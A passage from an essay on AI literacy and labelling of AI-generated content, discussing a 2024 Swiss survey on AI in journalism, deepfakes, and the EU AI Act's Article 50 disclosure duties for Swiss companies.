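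The check took perhaps five minutes. Literacy helped her suspect that the chatbot had mixed up countries, and she got the article number through skilled prompting. She also needed the judgement to see that this answer was worth checking, unlike the chatbot's recipe for lentil soup. A rule to "always check AI" would not have helped her make that distinction, and few people would follow it for long.

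### Transparency and labels

The woman in the example knew that she was talking to a machine, but people often don't know. AI literacy doesn't help readers to be careful with AI text that they take for a journalist's work, so transparency is a separate issue. In 2020 Diethelm told Surber that one test of a company's ethics is whether it communicates transparently about its use of new technologies. It is hard to find anything she has said since 2022 about labelling, misinformation, deepfakes (pictures, videos or sound recordings made or altered with AI to seem real) or how schools should teach AI.

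Her 2020 test does not specify what a company should disclose, to whom or when. A customer in a chat needs to know at the start that a machine is answering, so they can ask for a person. A job applicant needs to know before applying that software will sort the applications, and which criteria it will use. It is useful for a newspaper reader to know what the AI did and whether an editor checked the result.

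For *Künstliche Intelligenz im Journalismus*, Vogler, Fürst and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,287 people in German- and French-speaking Switzerland in July 2024. Most expected media companies to declare their use of AI, and not only when it writes the text. Nine in ten thought that journalists should always check information from AI. Only 12 per cent said that the media they used most explained their own use of AI.

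The same survey shows why an editor might prefer not to disclose the use of AI. Of the respondents, 83 per cent would read articles written without AI, 54 per cent would read articles that journalists wrote with its help, and 24 per cent would read articles written entirely by AI. The gap was wider when respondents were asked about paying, with 61 per cent willing to pay for journalism without AI and 25 per cent for journalism with AI support. People don't always do what they say in surveys, and attitudes may have changed since 2024. Still, a newspaper that declares a small amount of AI help risks losing readers to a rival that doesn't disclose its own.

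Labels could also make people doubt true information. Vogler and colleagues found that more than six in ten respondents expected AI in journalism to lead to more false news. Readers who expect this may assume that nobody checked an article labelled "AI-generated" and disbelieve it even when it is correct.

That would be partly a problem of literacy, because the reader draws the wrong conclusion from the label, and partly one of wording. "AI translated this article and an editor checked it" is much less likely to lead to that conclusion than "AI-generated". A good label describes how a text was made, but readers still have to judge whether it is true.

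Labels are least effective against people who intend to deceive. A fraudster who fakes a chief executive's voice will not label the recording, and once honest companies label their AI-generated recordings, an unlabelled fake may look more genuine. The Swiss foundation TA-SWISS, which assesses new technologies, has studied deepfakes and concluded that containing their abuse takes a mix of measures, as Stoltze reports in *Von Deepfakes und manipulierter Realität*. Labelling can be one of them, but a bank also needs a rule that staff call back on a known number before they transfer money.

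### EU labelling rules and Swiss firms

The most detailed labelling duties that Swiss firms face come from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Companies that supply chatbots must design them so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Suppliers of generative AI must mark its output so that other software can detect it, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. The Act as passed in 2024 set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, though the EU has since changed some of the Act's other deadlines.

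The German digital industry association BVDW (2024) points out that the Act restricts deepfakes but does not ban them in general. Obviously artistic or satirical works need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them. Publishers need not label AI text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The Act therefore requires less of newspapers than most of the Swiss respondents wanted in 2024, when they asked to be told about AI use even if journalists had checked the output.

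The Act can apply to companies outside the EU if they supply AI systems in the EU or if people there use the output. A Zurich retailer that builds its own chatbot and offers it to customers in Munich probably has to tell them they are talking to a machine. A local newspaper in Uri with no readers abroad probably has no duties under the Act, and its editors can largely decide whether to label its AI articles.
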